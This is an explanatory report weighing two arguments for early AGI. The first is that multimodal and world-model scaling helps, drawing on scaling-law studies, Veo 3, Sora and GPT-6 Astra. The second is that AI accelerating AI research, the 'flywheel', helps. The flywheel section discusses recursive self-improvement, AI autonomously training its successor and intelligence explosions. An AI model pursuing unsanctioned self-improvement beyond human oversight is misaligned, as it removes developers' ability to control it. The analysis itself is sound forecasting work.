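# Multimodal scaling and the AI flywheel: do models that help build models bring AGI closer?

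## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at almost all cognitive work. The heads of the companies trying to build it expect it soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in June 2026 that it was "only a few years out", according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review of the evidence by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours.

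Two arguments recur in the case for such early dates. The first is that training ever larger models on images, sound and video as well as text will bring general intelligence closer. The second, the flywheel argument, is that each generation of AI helps its developers make the next one, so progress speeds up. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

An 80,000 Hours article defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, but its extrapolation from revenue uses the looser standard of an AI that can do most remote work. A system could meet the looser standard well before the stricter one, so two forecasters who expect the same developments could give different dates for AGI.

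### The multimodal claim

A multimodal model learns from several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and video. A related kind of model, the world model, simulates an environment and predicts how it will change when someone acts in it. Announcing Google DeepMind's Genie 3 on 5 August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) wrote that world models "are also a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". They reasoned that developers can use the simulated worlds to train agents, which are AI systems that carry out long chains of actions to reach a goal. Google used the phrase again in October 2026, when *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor that adds sound and more natural human motion.

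Written out in full, the argument needs four premises.

1. AGI has to understand the physical world: how objects move, and what follows from an action.
2. Text conveys too little of this, while images, sound and video convey more.
3. Models that learn from such data keep improving, in a predictable way, as developers add computing power and data.
4. What the models gain carries over to general abilities such as planning and reasoning.

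Conclusion: scaling up multimodal models brings AGI closer.

Hassabis has asserted the premise about physical understanding, saying that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world", as quoted in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. The premise about text is weaker than it looks. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, and that even a vastly larger language model would never learn it. 80,000 Hours recounts that within months GPT-3.5 could answer the question with some consistency, and that GPT-4 answered it easily. One example does not show that text is enough, but it is a reason not to guess what models can't learn from text.

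Premise 3 relies on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as computing power, model size or data grows. Premise 4 is the one sceptics attack. Eric Hal Schwartz objected in a TechRadar opinion piece, *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, that a model can produce convincing fake worlds without understanding the real one.

Some versions of the claim are also stronger than others. Hassabis treats physical understanding as a requirement for AGI, while the Genie team treats simulated worlds as a training ground. *Visual General Intelligence*, a white paper that Google DeepMind lists among its publications, goes furthest and asks whether learning from images and video could itself be a route to AGI, much as learning from text was for the GPT models. The requirement alone is not an argument for early AGI, and if models are slow to gain physical understanding,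 it is a reason to expect AGI later.

### The flywheel claim

In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that "AI is already accelerating the development of AI systems". Concluding from this that AGI will arrive early requires three premises.

1. AI models do a useful share of the work of building new models.
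2. With that help, developers reach the next level of capability sooner than they otherwise would.
3. The better model then helps more than its predecessor did, by enough to outweigh whatever makes further progress harder.

Conclusion: progress speeds up, and AGI arrives earlier than past trends suggest.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which people have argued over for a long time.

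In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, took up the argument in 2001 and again in 2008, and popularised the name "recursive self-improvement" for it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues think it plausible that he also coined the term (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Yudkowsky stressed that this loop differs from ordinary technical progress because an AI that redesigns itself can become a better designer, whereas better tools leave the human brain unchanged.

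Good and Yudkowsky treated these machines as hypothetical, but the laboratories now predict when they will arrive. In December 2025, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" could arrive within one to two years, Fortune (2026) reported. In May, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the odds at more than 60% that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

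The term "recursive self-improvement" now has several meanings. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, which they say has not happened and is not inevitable. A month earlier, Axios applied it to AI that merely helps speed up AI research, and by that definition it is already under way. 80,000 Hours uses it for something in between, where AI helps enough to make progress noticeably faster.

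### Three loops called a flywheel

"Flywheel" is just as slippery, because people use it for at least three loops that run on different fuel.

In the data loop, using a model produces training material for the next one, without any model having to do research. An agent completes a task for a customer, and the record of the task becomes a training example for its successor. Developers can also generate the material themselves. 80,000 Hours gives an example in which developers have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on those. The new model can then solve harder problems and so supply harder examples. This method works best where a computer can check the answer quickly.

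The flywheel claim is about the research loop, in which models write the code, run the experiments and increasingly suggest what to try next. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, break this loop into two steps: better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, and that workforce builds still better systems. The loop can run quickly because a developer can use an improved model almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

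In the money loop, revenue pays for chips, the chips train better models, and better models bring in more revenue. The loop can go no faster than factories can produce chips. 80,000 Hours puts frontier AI's annualised revenue at around $100 billion in September 2026, after more than tripling every year for four years, compared with a projected cost of about $10 billion for a very large training run. This loop would work even if AI contributed nothing to research, and many growing industries have financed their expansion the same way.

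Company statements often don't make clear which loop they describe. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) told developers on 19 May that Google's internal AI coding tools were processing more than three trillion tokens (the small units of data that models read and write) a day. He said of Google's newest Gemini model, "This scale created a powerful feedback loop helping us improve 3.5". He could have meant that the tools helped Google's engineers build faster, that heavy use exposed faults and supplied training data, or both.

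Evidence for one loop is not evidence for another. For example, soaring revenue does not show that models can do research. But the loops do feed each other. Cunningham and colleagues include in their model a path from economic output back to compute and data, which could relieve shortages that would otherwise stall the research loop. The multimodal claim is relevant to the data loop because simulated worlds become another source of data if agents can learn useful skills in them.

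### Units of progress

Training compute is the number of operations a computer performs to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if a new method reaches that level with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year.

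Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 100 units of compute. This year the developer uses 400 units, and better methods mean that any given result takes only a third as much compute as before. The new training run is equivalent to 400 × 3 = 1,200 of last year's units, so effective compute has grown twelvefold while physical compute has grown fourfold. 80,000 Hours uses these annual growth rates. The money loop raises the 400, and the research loop raises the 3.

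The multiplication is a simplification. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a full account of efficiency would have to include the model's scale and the abilities being considered, so the factor of 3 is not fixed. Historically, each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a steady gain across many tests, so twelve times the effective compute does not make a model twelve times as able.

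The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures models' ability by combining many benchmarks into a single score. Individual benchmarks stop being informative once models approach full marks, but a combined score allows comparisons between models from different years, even if nobody ran them on the same tests.

The other common measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Anthropic's essay describes a later model as able to "work for" at least 16 hours, which sounds like the model's running time, but the figure refers to human hours. The time horizon also depends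 heavily on the success rate required. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models in September 2026 had passed 16 hours at 50% reliability but managed only about three at 80%. METR's tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the time horizon is more relevant to the research loop than to general intelligence.

### Three conclusions that run together

These measures make it easier to distinguish three conclusions that people tend to merge when discussing the flywheel: that AI helps with research, that AI makes capabilities improve faster, and that progress feeds itself without limit.

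Help with research is the easiest to show. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Even a real gain in coding speeds up model development by a smaller amount, because coding is only part of the work. If coding is half of an engineer's job and becomes ten times faster, while the other half takes as long as before, the whole job takes 55% of the old time and output rises about 1.8-fold. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. At Anthropic, human code review became the bottleneck. Research also has to wait for experiments, and faster coding does not supply the computing power to run them.

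Progress can be "faster than without AI" but not "faster than before". In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Suppose that keeping up last year's pace takes twice as much research work this year, and that AI doubles what the staff get done. Progress then holds steady instead of slowing, so AI helps but there is no acceleration. The comparison with the past is the one that matters for forecasting, because a trend line through recent years already includes whatever help AI gave in those years. Adding the flywheel's effect to that line counts some of that help twice.

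If capabilities are improving faster than before, the cause may lie outside the loop. Companies have been buying more chips and hiring more researchers, and 80,000 Hours expects that growth to run into bottlenecks around 2030. AI may also have given research a one-time boost. If coding agents double the pace of research and later models add nothing further, the pace stays at double. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term self-sustaining acceleration for progress that keeps speeding up while human labour and compute stay fixed. This requires a 1% gain in efficiency to raise the rate of new discoveries by more than 1%. Good skipped this condition when he wrote "unquestionably", since each improvement could still be harder to reach than the last, even for a machine able to do all the research.

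"Without limit" is a stronger claim still, because acceleration can sustain itself for a time and then die away as data or compute runs short. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, use the same phrase for a burst, which can end, in which years of advances happen within months or less. Both groups judge that AI's contribution to research is growing but still too small to set off an intelligence explosion as they define it.

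Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not lead to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires. Each model could be far better than the last at tuning its successor but only a little better at everything else.

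## Why training on images, sound and video might bring AGI closer

People who expect multimodal training to bring AGI closer have four reasons. Other media could supply data when good text runs short. What a model learns from one medium could improve its work in another. Predicting video could teach a model how the physical world behaves. And a model that can see and act could do jobs that a text-only model can't. Each reason needs its own evidence, and the events of 2026 have supported some more than others.

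### More data when text runs short

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and the supply is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), published by Epoch AI, estimates the stock of usable public text at around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the value of training on the same text more than once. The 90% confidence interval is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, developers would be training on the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. They would get there sooner by "overtraining", which means training a smaller model on more text than makes the best use of the training compute, usually because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

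*Beyond Language Modeling*, a paper from Meta and New York University, cites this shortage as a reason for multimodal training. According to The Decoder, the paper argues that good text is running out and that text was only ever a "lossy compression of reality". The second problem would remain even if the supply of text were endless.

Video looks like the obvious source of more training data, but there is no standard estimate of how much exists, and a count in tokens would be hard to interpret because it depends on how the video is encoded. Meta trained its video model V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the abstract quoted in a forum post, *LLMs have made no progress on any of these problems*. If software turns each second of video into 250 tokens, a million hours comes to 0.9 trillion tokens, which is tiny compared with 300 trillion tokens of text. At 2,500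 tokens a second, the same footage comes to 9 trillion. In either case, much of the footage is redundant because each frame is usually almost identical to the last.

So the size of the reserve matters less than how much a model learns from each hour of it. The data argument also assumes that the shortage of text will slow developers down, which it may not. Villalobos and colleagues list learning from data-rich domains as only one way around the shortage. Others include synthetic data, which developers already generate for the data loop, and methods that get more out of each token. If models keep improving quickly after developers have used up the public text, with little video added, the data argument will be wrong even though its premise about text was correct.

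### Lessons that carry over

The second, more ambitious argument is that training on images or video would make a model better at tasks that involve neither. Researchers call this cross-modal transfer. In *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, the researcher alexiglad writes that it has become "something of an obsession at frontier labs".

Some of the hope comes from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) describes it as the idea that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow larger and learn from more varied data and tasks. Researchers test this by comparing how different models arrange the same things. If a language model places the captions for a dog and a wolf close together and the caption for a teapot far away, a vision model should arrange the photographs similarly.

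Convergence could be evidence against transfer, because if a model trained only on text ends up with nearly the same picture of the world as one trained on video, the video has little left to add. The hypothesis supports the multimodal claim only if other media get a model to that shared picture more efficiently, or fill in parts that text leaves out. The direct test is to train two models on the same text and give one of them images or video as well. If the model with the extra media does better on text-only problems, lessons carry over, but if it does worse, the media are competing for its capacity.

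Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, thinks the usual designs make transfer difficult. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a June 2025 essay in The Gradient, he describes how developers often train a separate network for each medium and then join the networks by mapping everything into a common space. Early versions pushed a picture and its caption towards the same point in that space. But a picture has many correct captions, and one instruction can be carried out with many movements. Later designs are less rigid but still depend on a separate decoder for each medium to supply the details. The part of the model that draws could therefore represent a concept slightly differently from the part that writes.

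Spiegel also doubts that predicting text gives a model much understanding of the world. One network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello picked up shortcuts that don't hold in every possible game. Spiegel sees this as the general problem with next-token prediction, because a network will probably learn shortcuts if they are easier to learn than a model of the world.

Spiegel agrees that AGI must understand the physical world, but calls the multimodal strategy "sure to fail in the near term". Spiegel instead proposes a single perception system for text, images and video, and a single action system that produces both words and movements. Developers have moved partly in that direction. For example, the Meta and New York University team studied multimodal models trained from scratch, which at least avoids the problem of joining already trained parts. Spiegel's objection about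 data is harder to answer. Scaling worked for text and images because the internet held huge amounts of both, but there is no comparable collection of data from bodies acting in the world and sensing the results.

### Physics from predicting video

Ordinary video might make up for some of that missing experience. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) describe the case made by proponents of video models. They argue that it is hard to predict the next frame of a video without some idea of how objects move, that they fall down rather than up, and how juice changes the colour of a glass of water. They also point out that language models learned a great deal from an equally simple task. But video models may only be sophisticated pixel predictors that produce convincing images without any grasp of the physics. Motamed and colleagues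 built a benchmark, Physics-IQ, to test whether the models understand physics.

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) introduced Sora, a model trained to remove noise that its developers had added to small blocks of video, each covering a patch of the picture over a short time. The developers built in no rules about three-dimensional space, but objects in Sora's videos often stayed consistent as the camera moved, and often still existed after something had passed in front of them. OpenAI described these abilities as "purely phenomena of scale" and concluded that further scaling was a promising path to simulators of the physical world. It also admitted that Sora got basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering.

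By September 2025 OpenAI was making bolder claims. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compared the original Sora to GPT-1 and suggested that Sora 2 might be the "GPT‑3.5 moment for video". In older models, a basketball that missed the hoop might teleport into it because the user had asked for a basket, while in Sora 2 it bounced off the backboard. The announcement also conceded that training on large-scale video was still "in [its] infancy compared to language".

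The most detailed case for video comes from Google DeepMind's *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), which three of the Physics-IQ paper's five authors helped to write. The researchers gave the video model Veo 3 an image and a written instruction, then checked whether the eight-second video it generated carried out the task. They did this 18,384 times, with tasks Google had not trained the model to do. In one, a red circle had to travel through a maze without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5×5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier.

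When the researchers wrote mazes out in text characters, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes but worse on 9×9 ones. It generally did poorly when it had to read the maze from a picture. This suggests that some problems are easier to work through in images than in words. Wiedemer and colleagues call working through a problem in images "chain-of-frames", by analogy with the written reasoning of language models.

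These results show that training on video teaches a model more than how to make videos, but they are weaker evidence of reasoning. A score over ten attempts requires only one success, and somebody still has to pick out the right video. Performance also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On one set of symmetry puzzles, the best and worst prompts scored 64 percentage points apart. A language model rewrote the prompts before they reached Veo 3, and it probably solved some tasks itself, such as Sudoku. Specialised vision models were still ahead, scoring 0.90 at detecting edges against Veo 3's 0.77.

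Robotics offers a more practical test, because a robot that predicts wrongly can fail at its task. After training on its million hours of video, Meta's V-JEPA 2 needed less than 62 hours of robot data to learn to plan robot actions. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues explain in *mimic-video* why video might help. A robot model that starts from captioned images has to use scarce robot data to learn both how things move and how to control them. One that starts from video has already learned something about how things move, so the robot data only has to teach control. This partly answers Spiegel, because the missing data on physical experience may not need to be as extensive as the text used to train language models.

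### What text has that video lacks

None of this explains why language models became so much more capable than video models. Sergey Levine, who studies robot learning, addressed that question in a June 2025 essay for the newsletter *Learning and Control*. If language models succeed for the obvious reason, that next-token prediction resembles the way minds learn, the same method should work at least as well on video, which shows the world directly.

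Levine proposes another explanation in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*. People wrote the text that language models train on, so a model that learns to predict it learns to imitate the products of human thought. The model gets "a crude copy of human cognitive processes" without discovering how people acquired them. Video can show a ball falling, but it seldom records the reasoning of the person watching. On this account, training on more video could make a model excellent at predicting how balls fall without making it any better at planning a project or proving a theorem.

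Levine co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in an interview, so he does not oppose learning from physical experience. He disputes the step from knowing physics to general intelligence. His argument also suggests a reply to the complaint that text is a "lossy compression" of the world. Text does leave out most of the physical world, but it keeps explanations, plans, corrections and arguments, which may be exactly what a model needs to reason.

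The Veo 3 study, which came out three months later, is the best available reply. It describes a video model solving problems step by step that nobody had trained it to solve. Someone could also reply that video models would reason better if developers put as much effort into them as they have put into language models. That may be right, but it is a prediction, and Levine's account predicts instead that greater scale will keep improving the physics while gains in abstract reasoning stay small. Mazes and symmetry puzzles don't settle which prediction is right, because they are visual problems.

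### Work that needs sight and movement

The last argument is that a system that can only read and write can't do some kinds of work. This argument doesn't depend on video making a model cleverer. Google made a strong version of the claim when it announced *Project Genie*, a tool for exploring generated worlds, saying that building AGI "requires systems that navigate the diversity of the real world".

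Whether training on images, sound and video brings AGI closer depends on how AGI is defined. Spiegel insists that AGI must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. A text-only model could never qualify under that definition, however good its reasoning. If AGI means matching people at cognitive work, those physical tasks aren't required, but sight still matters because so much office work involves screens, diagrams and drawings. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it showed the model navigating a government website and building a 3D model of a car's transmission (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

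World models are meant to help with the physical side by giving agents somewhere to practise. In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledged that Genie 3 could keep up an interaction for only a few minutes, gave agents a limited range of actions and had trouble with several agents at once. Vincent Sitzmann of MIT expects embodied AI to have a breakthrough like the one language models had, but in MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* he describes an AI that could work out how to use an unfamiliar robot body as a "decades-out goal".

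Then Astra turned out to be able to control robots. Earlier language models had mostly planned what robots should do. In 2022 Google's SayCan used one to work out that cleaning up a spill means first fetching a rag, and left the movements to other software. Astra can specify the exact positions that a robot's gripper should move to. According to Williams, it was briefly the top-rated model on the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of models built specially for robots. In one demonstration, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and Astra completed the task with a robot arm on the first attempt.

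That demonstration appears in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report that also includes weaker results. Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. When it directly controlled a four-legged robot's walk, at 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds because it could not respond fast enough. Even on slower tasks, it often pauses for seconds between movements. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton doctoral student, told Williams that Astra would not "just take over everything" in robotics, since it is slow to react and far too large to run on board a robot.

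OpenAI nevertheless changed its plans. At the start of 2026, its researchers assumed that building on Sora and similar models was the best route to robots. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that by November the company had disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. OpenAI said it did this because its general-purpose models had proved directly applicable to robots. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, took the move to mean that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem".

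### Do the gains in mathematics and code weaken the claim?

Models improved enormously at mathematics and programming in 2025 and 2026, led by progress in text and code. This alone is weak evidence of physical understanding, because mathematics and code consist of symbols, and Spiegel argued that sweeping a floor does not. A sceptic about text could accept every proof and program and still expect the models to fail at washing dishes.

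The robot results are more awkward for that sceptic, because some of them come from skill at programming. In Nvidia's ASPIRE system, a coding agent writes a control program for a robot, runs it, and uses the record of what went wrong to fix it. When Nvidia switched the agent's underlying model to Astra, it succeeded on 99% of the 80 tasks in LIBERO-Pro, a simulated benchmark, after a single night, according to 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026). On another benchmark, RoboLab-120, Astra scored 74.8% when it worked through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 66.3% when it issued the movements itself, while specialised robot models scored 51%, according to 宋's *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (2026). So there is transfer between kinds of data, but here much of it seems to run from code to the physical world, the reverse of what would support the multimodal claim.

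Astra takes in images as well as text, though. It watches the robot through a camera, and ASPIRE's records include what the vision system recognised and where the arm collided. None of this would work without images. The results undermine the narrower belief that ever larger video-generating models are the way to physical competence. OpenAI held that belief in January 2026 and had dropped it by November.

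Money was also a factor. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a great deal of computing power when every leading laboratory was short of it, and that OpenAI had announced in March that it would close the app. At that point the company still said that Sora's researchers would continue working on world simulation for robots. Its competitors xAI and Google carried on with video, and The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI has since had a plan to bring Sora back. Laboratories with much the same evidence have therefore made different decisions about video.

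A forecast of AGI needs to compare the gain from spending a unit of compute on video with the gain from spending it on text and code. Rapid progress in mathematics and programming raises the gain that video has to match. It also makes multimodal training less important to the research loop, which runs largely on code. Video could still make a large difference in the tasks that Astra fails, such as fitting a puzzle piece into its slot, but those count towards AGI only for people who include manual work in the definition.

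## What scaling experiments on multimodal models have found

Researchers run scaling-law experiments to compare the returns on different uses of compute. They train dozens or hundreds of fairly small models, varying the model size and the amount of training data, then measure each model's loss on data it was not trained on. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and it would be zero if the model predicted every token correctly and with certainty. The researchers then fit a formula to the losses and use it to predict the loss of models that would cost too much to train as an experiment.

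### What the exponent means

The usual formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grows, at rates set by α and β. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every word that somebody else will write.

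Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so researchers can also look for the lowest loss at each level of compute. Those points tend to lie on a simpler curve. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained 457 models on text and images, and their main fit was

L = 29.574 × C^(−0.0492)

where C is the number of operations. At 10²¹ operations this gives a loss of 2.74. At 10²² it gives 2.45, which is about 11% lower, because 10 to the power of −0.049 is about 0.89. The next tenfold increase takes off 11% of what is left. Halving the loss would take more than a million times the compute.

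The percentages make the gains look smaller than they are because the loss is logarithmic. Researchers often convert it to perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In the example, ten times the compute cuts perplexity from about 15.5 to 11.5.

The simple curve must also flatten eventually, because the fuller formula has a minimum loss, E, of 1.90. The simple formula would fall below that at about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, over a hundred times the scale of the experiments. Shukor and colleagues say that extrapolating to extreme model sizes is still an open question.

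### One network or two

Many multimodal systems join a separate vision network to a language model, a design called late fusion. In early fusion, a single network processes image patches and text together from the start of training. Shukor and colleagues compared the two designs using models with 0.3 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 400 billion tokens of plain text, captioned images and documents that mix text with pictures. They trained both designs from scratch so that neither had the advantage of earlier training.

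Early and late fusion did about equally well for the same compute, with scaling exponents of 0.0492 and 0.0494. Early fusion was slightly better in small models, trained faster and used less memory. Joining separate networks made little difference to performance for a given amount of compute, although Spiegel had argued that it holds multimodal models back.

Both designs improved with scale at nearly the same rate as GPT-3, a text-only model with an exponent of 0.048. The exponent for the multimodal models stayed between 0.046 and 0.049 when the researchers changed the mixture of training data. This supports the premise that multimodal models improve predictably with scale, but it gives little sign that training on images makes them improve faster. Ten times the compute lowered the multimodal models' loss by 13% on captions and by 9% on plain text.

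The researchers also tried a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. With eight experts and one in use at a time, it had a lower loss than an ordinary dense model that used the same number of parameters per token, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. The exponent barely changed, at about 0.047, so the design started from a lower loss but improved at roughly the same rate. Some experts came to specialise in images or text on their own, which worked better than assigning them in advance.

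Researchers disagree about when to introduce images during training. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) reports that a model with a billion parameters did best on almost every visual test when it had first completed 80% of its text training. But *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, found that with a fixed budget of a trillion tokens, the longer a model trained on text alone, the worse it did on most visual tests.

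### How much visual data a model needs

Shukor's models took in images but produced only text, so their loss doesn't measure how well a model can learn to predict images. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models both to predict the next token of text and to generate images and video frames by removing noise that the researchers had added. They trained every model from scratch, so none could draw on what an earlier language model had learned.

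The researchers fixed a compute budget and trained models of several sizes within it to find out how much data each medium needs. A larger model can train on fewer tokens within the same budget, so one size gives the lowest loss. Repeating this with bigger budgets shows how the best model size and amount of data grow with compute. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) estimated the same quantities from 268 training runs of mixture-of-experts models on text, images and audio. The table gives the exponents from both studies.

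| Study and design | Text: model size | Text: data | Vision: model size | Vision: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, mixture of experts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the dense models, ten times the compute requires 3.4 times as much text but 4.3 times as much visual data. Tong and colleagues calculate that the ideal ratio of visual data to text grows 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold between 1 billion and a trillion. A developer training one dense model would therefore have to give it too little visual data or use extra compute to train it on more text than it needs.

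Mixture-of-experts models reduce the problem because they use compute best when trained on more text as well, which halves the gap between the exponents. By the same arithmetic, the factor of 51 falls to roughly ten, counting only the parameters each token uses.

Khandelwal and colleagues found no such gap. They converted images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and trained the model to predict them one after another, as it would predict words. The need for so much visual data may therefore come partly from the way Tong and colleagues represented images and trained on them. If the gap does hold at larger scales, it weakens the argument that video can make up for a shortage of text, because models would need much more of it. Showing a model the same images again helps less each time. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass is worth 63% of the same amount of fresh data, a third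 pass 23% and a fifth 3%.

Tong and colleagues also tested whether their models could predict what a moving robot would see. The model received four camera frames and a movement written as text, then generated the next view. Planning software used these predictions to search for a route. It sampled 120 sequences of eight moves at a time and favoured those whose final view looked most like the goal.

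Models trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of ordinary video planned better routes than models trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. With the total fixed at 200 billion tokens, raising the share of navigation data above 1% brought almost no gain. The model also responded to commands unlike any in its navigation data, such as "get out of the shadow!" This is good evidence that models learn something about movement and space from general video, and it supports the hope that robots will need only a little data of their own. But the task is a short drive towards a known view, which is much narrower than general planning.

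### Whether images and video improve reasoning in text

The multimodal claim needs more than better vision, since its last premise is that the gains carry over to general abilities.

Tong and colleagues trained models on 520 billion tokens of text, with and without another 520 billion tokens of visual and other multimodal data. The added data made little difference to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model trained with raw video predicted familiar web text slightly better than the text-only model did, and an unfamiliar collection of notes slightly worse. Models trained with captioned images did worse on both, which the researchers attribute to captions being unlike ordinary prose. Doubling the training data by adding video therefore did little harm to text prediction but brought almost no gain.

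*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* measured how training on visual data affects language ability, and how training on text affects visual ability. When the researchers held text at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of image-captioning data, scores on language tests fell slightly. Training the model to generate images had no clear effect on those scores. But when they held the visual data fixed and added text, the model improved on every group of visual tests. Skills transferred mainly from language to vision, much as Astra's skill at programming carried over to robots.

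One of the study's experiments casts doubt on the usual explanation for the gains that do occur, which is that images teach a model about the physical world. The researchers paired text with images of varying complexity and compared each model with one trained on the text alone. Single-colour rectangles improved text perplexity by 0.211 and random noise improved it by 0.183, while video worsened it by 0.052 and natural photographs by 0.075. Rectangles and noise can't teach a model how objects fall, so these gains did not come from knowledge of the physical world. The researchers attribute them to sharing parts of the network, a benefit that competition for capacity outweighs once the images become complex.

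That experiment added images to a fixed amount of text. When the total budget is fixed instead, images also displace text. In runs of a trillion tokens, cutting the share of text from 90% to 50% lowered average accuracy on 11 language tests from 48.1% to 46.6%, a modest loss for a model that can also process images.

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated how much visual data interferes with learning from text. In their formula, the effective amount of text is the actual amount multiplied by e^(−0.558h), where h is the share of visual data in the training mixture. With a trillion tokens of text and 100 billion of images, h is about 0.09 and the multiplier is about 0.95, so adding the images has the same effect as removing around 50 billion tokens of text. Visual data also takes up some of the model's capacity, although that penalty shrinks as models grow. Audio had no reliable effect on text.

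These studies mostly measure perplexity or performance on simple questions, so they could miss an effect on harder reasoning. Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) included tests of mathematics and multi-step reasoning in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*. They trained an existing language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 64 billion tokens of YouTube frames without captions. They then gave this model and the original model the same further training on questions about images.

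The model trained on the video averaged 48.9 on 14 text tests, compared with 48.0 for the copy. Both scored below the original model's 51.4, and the largest losses were in reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 73.4%, the video model 54.8% and the copy 49.9%. Training on the image questions caused most of these losses, probably because that stage included no text-only examples. Developers of earlier models reduced similar losses by including some.

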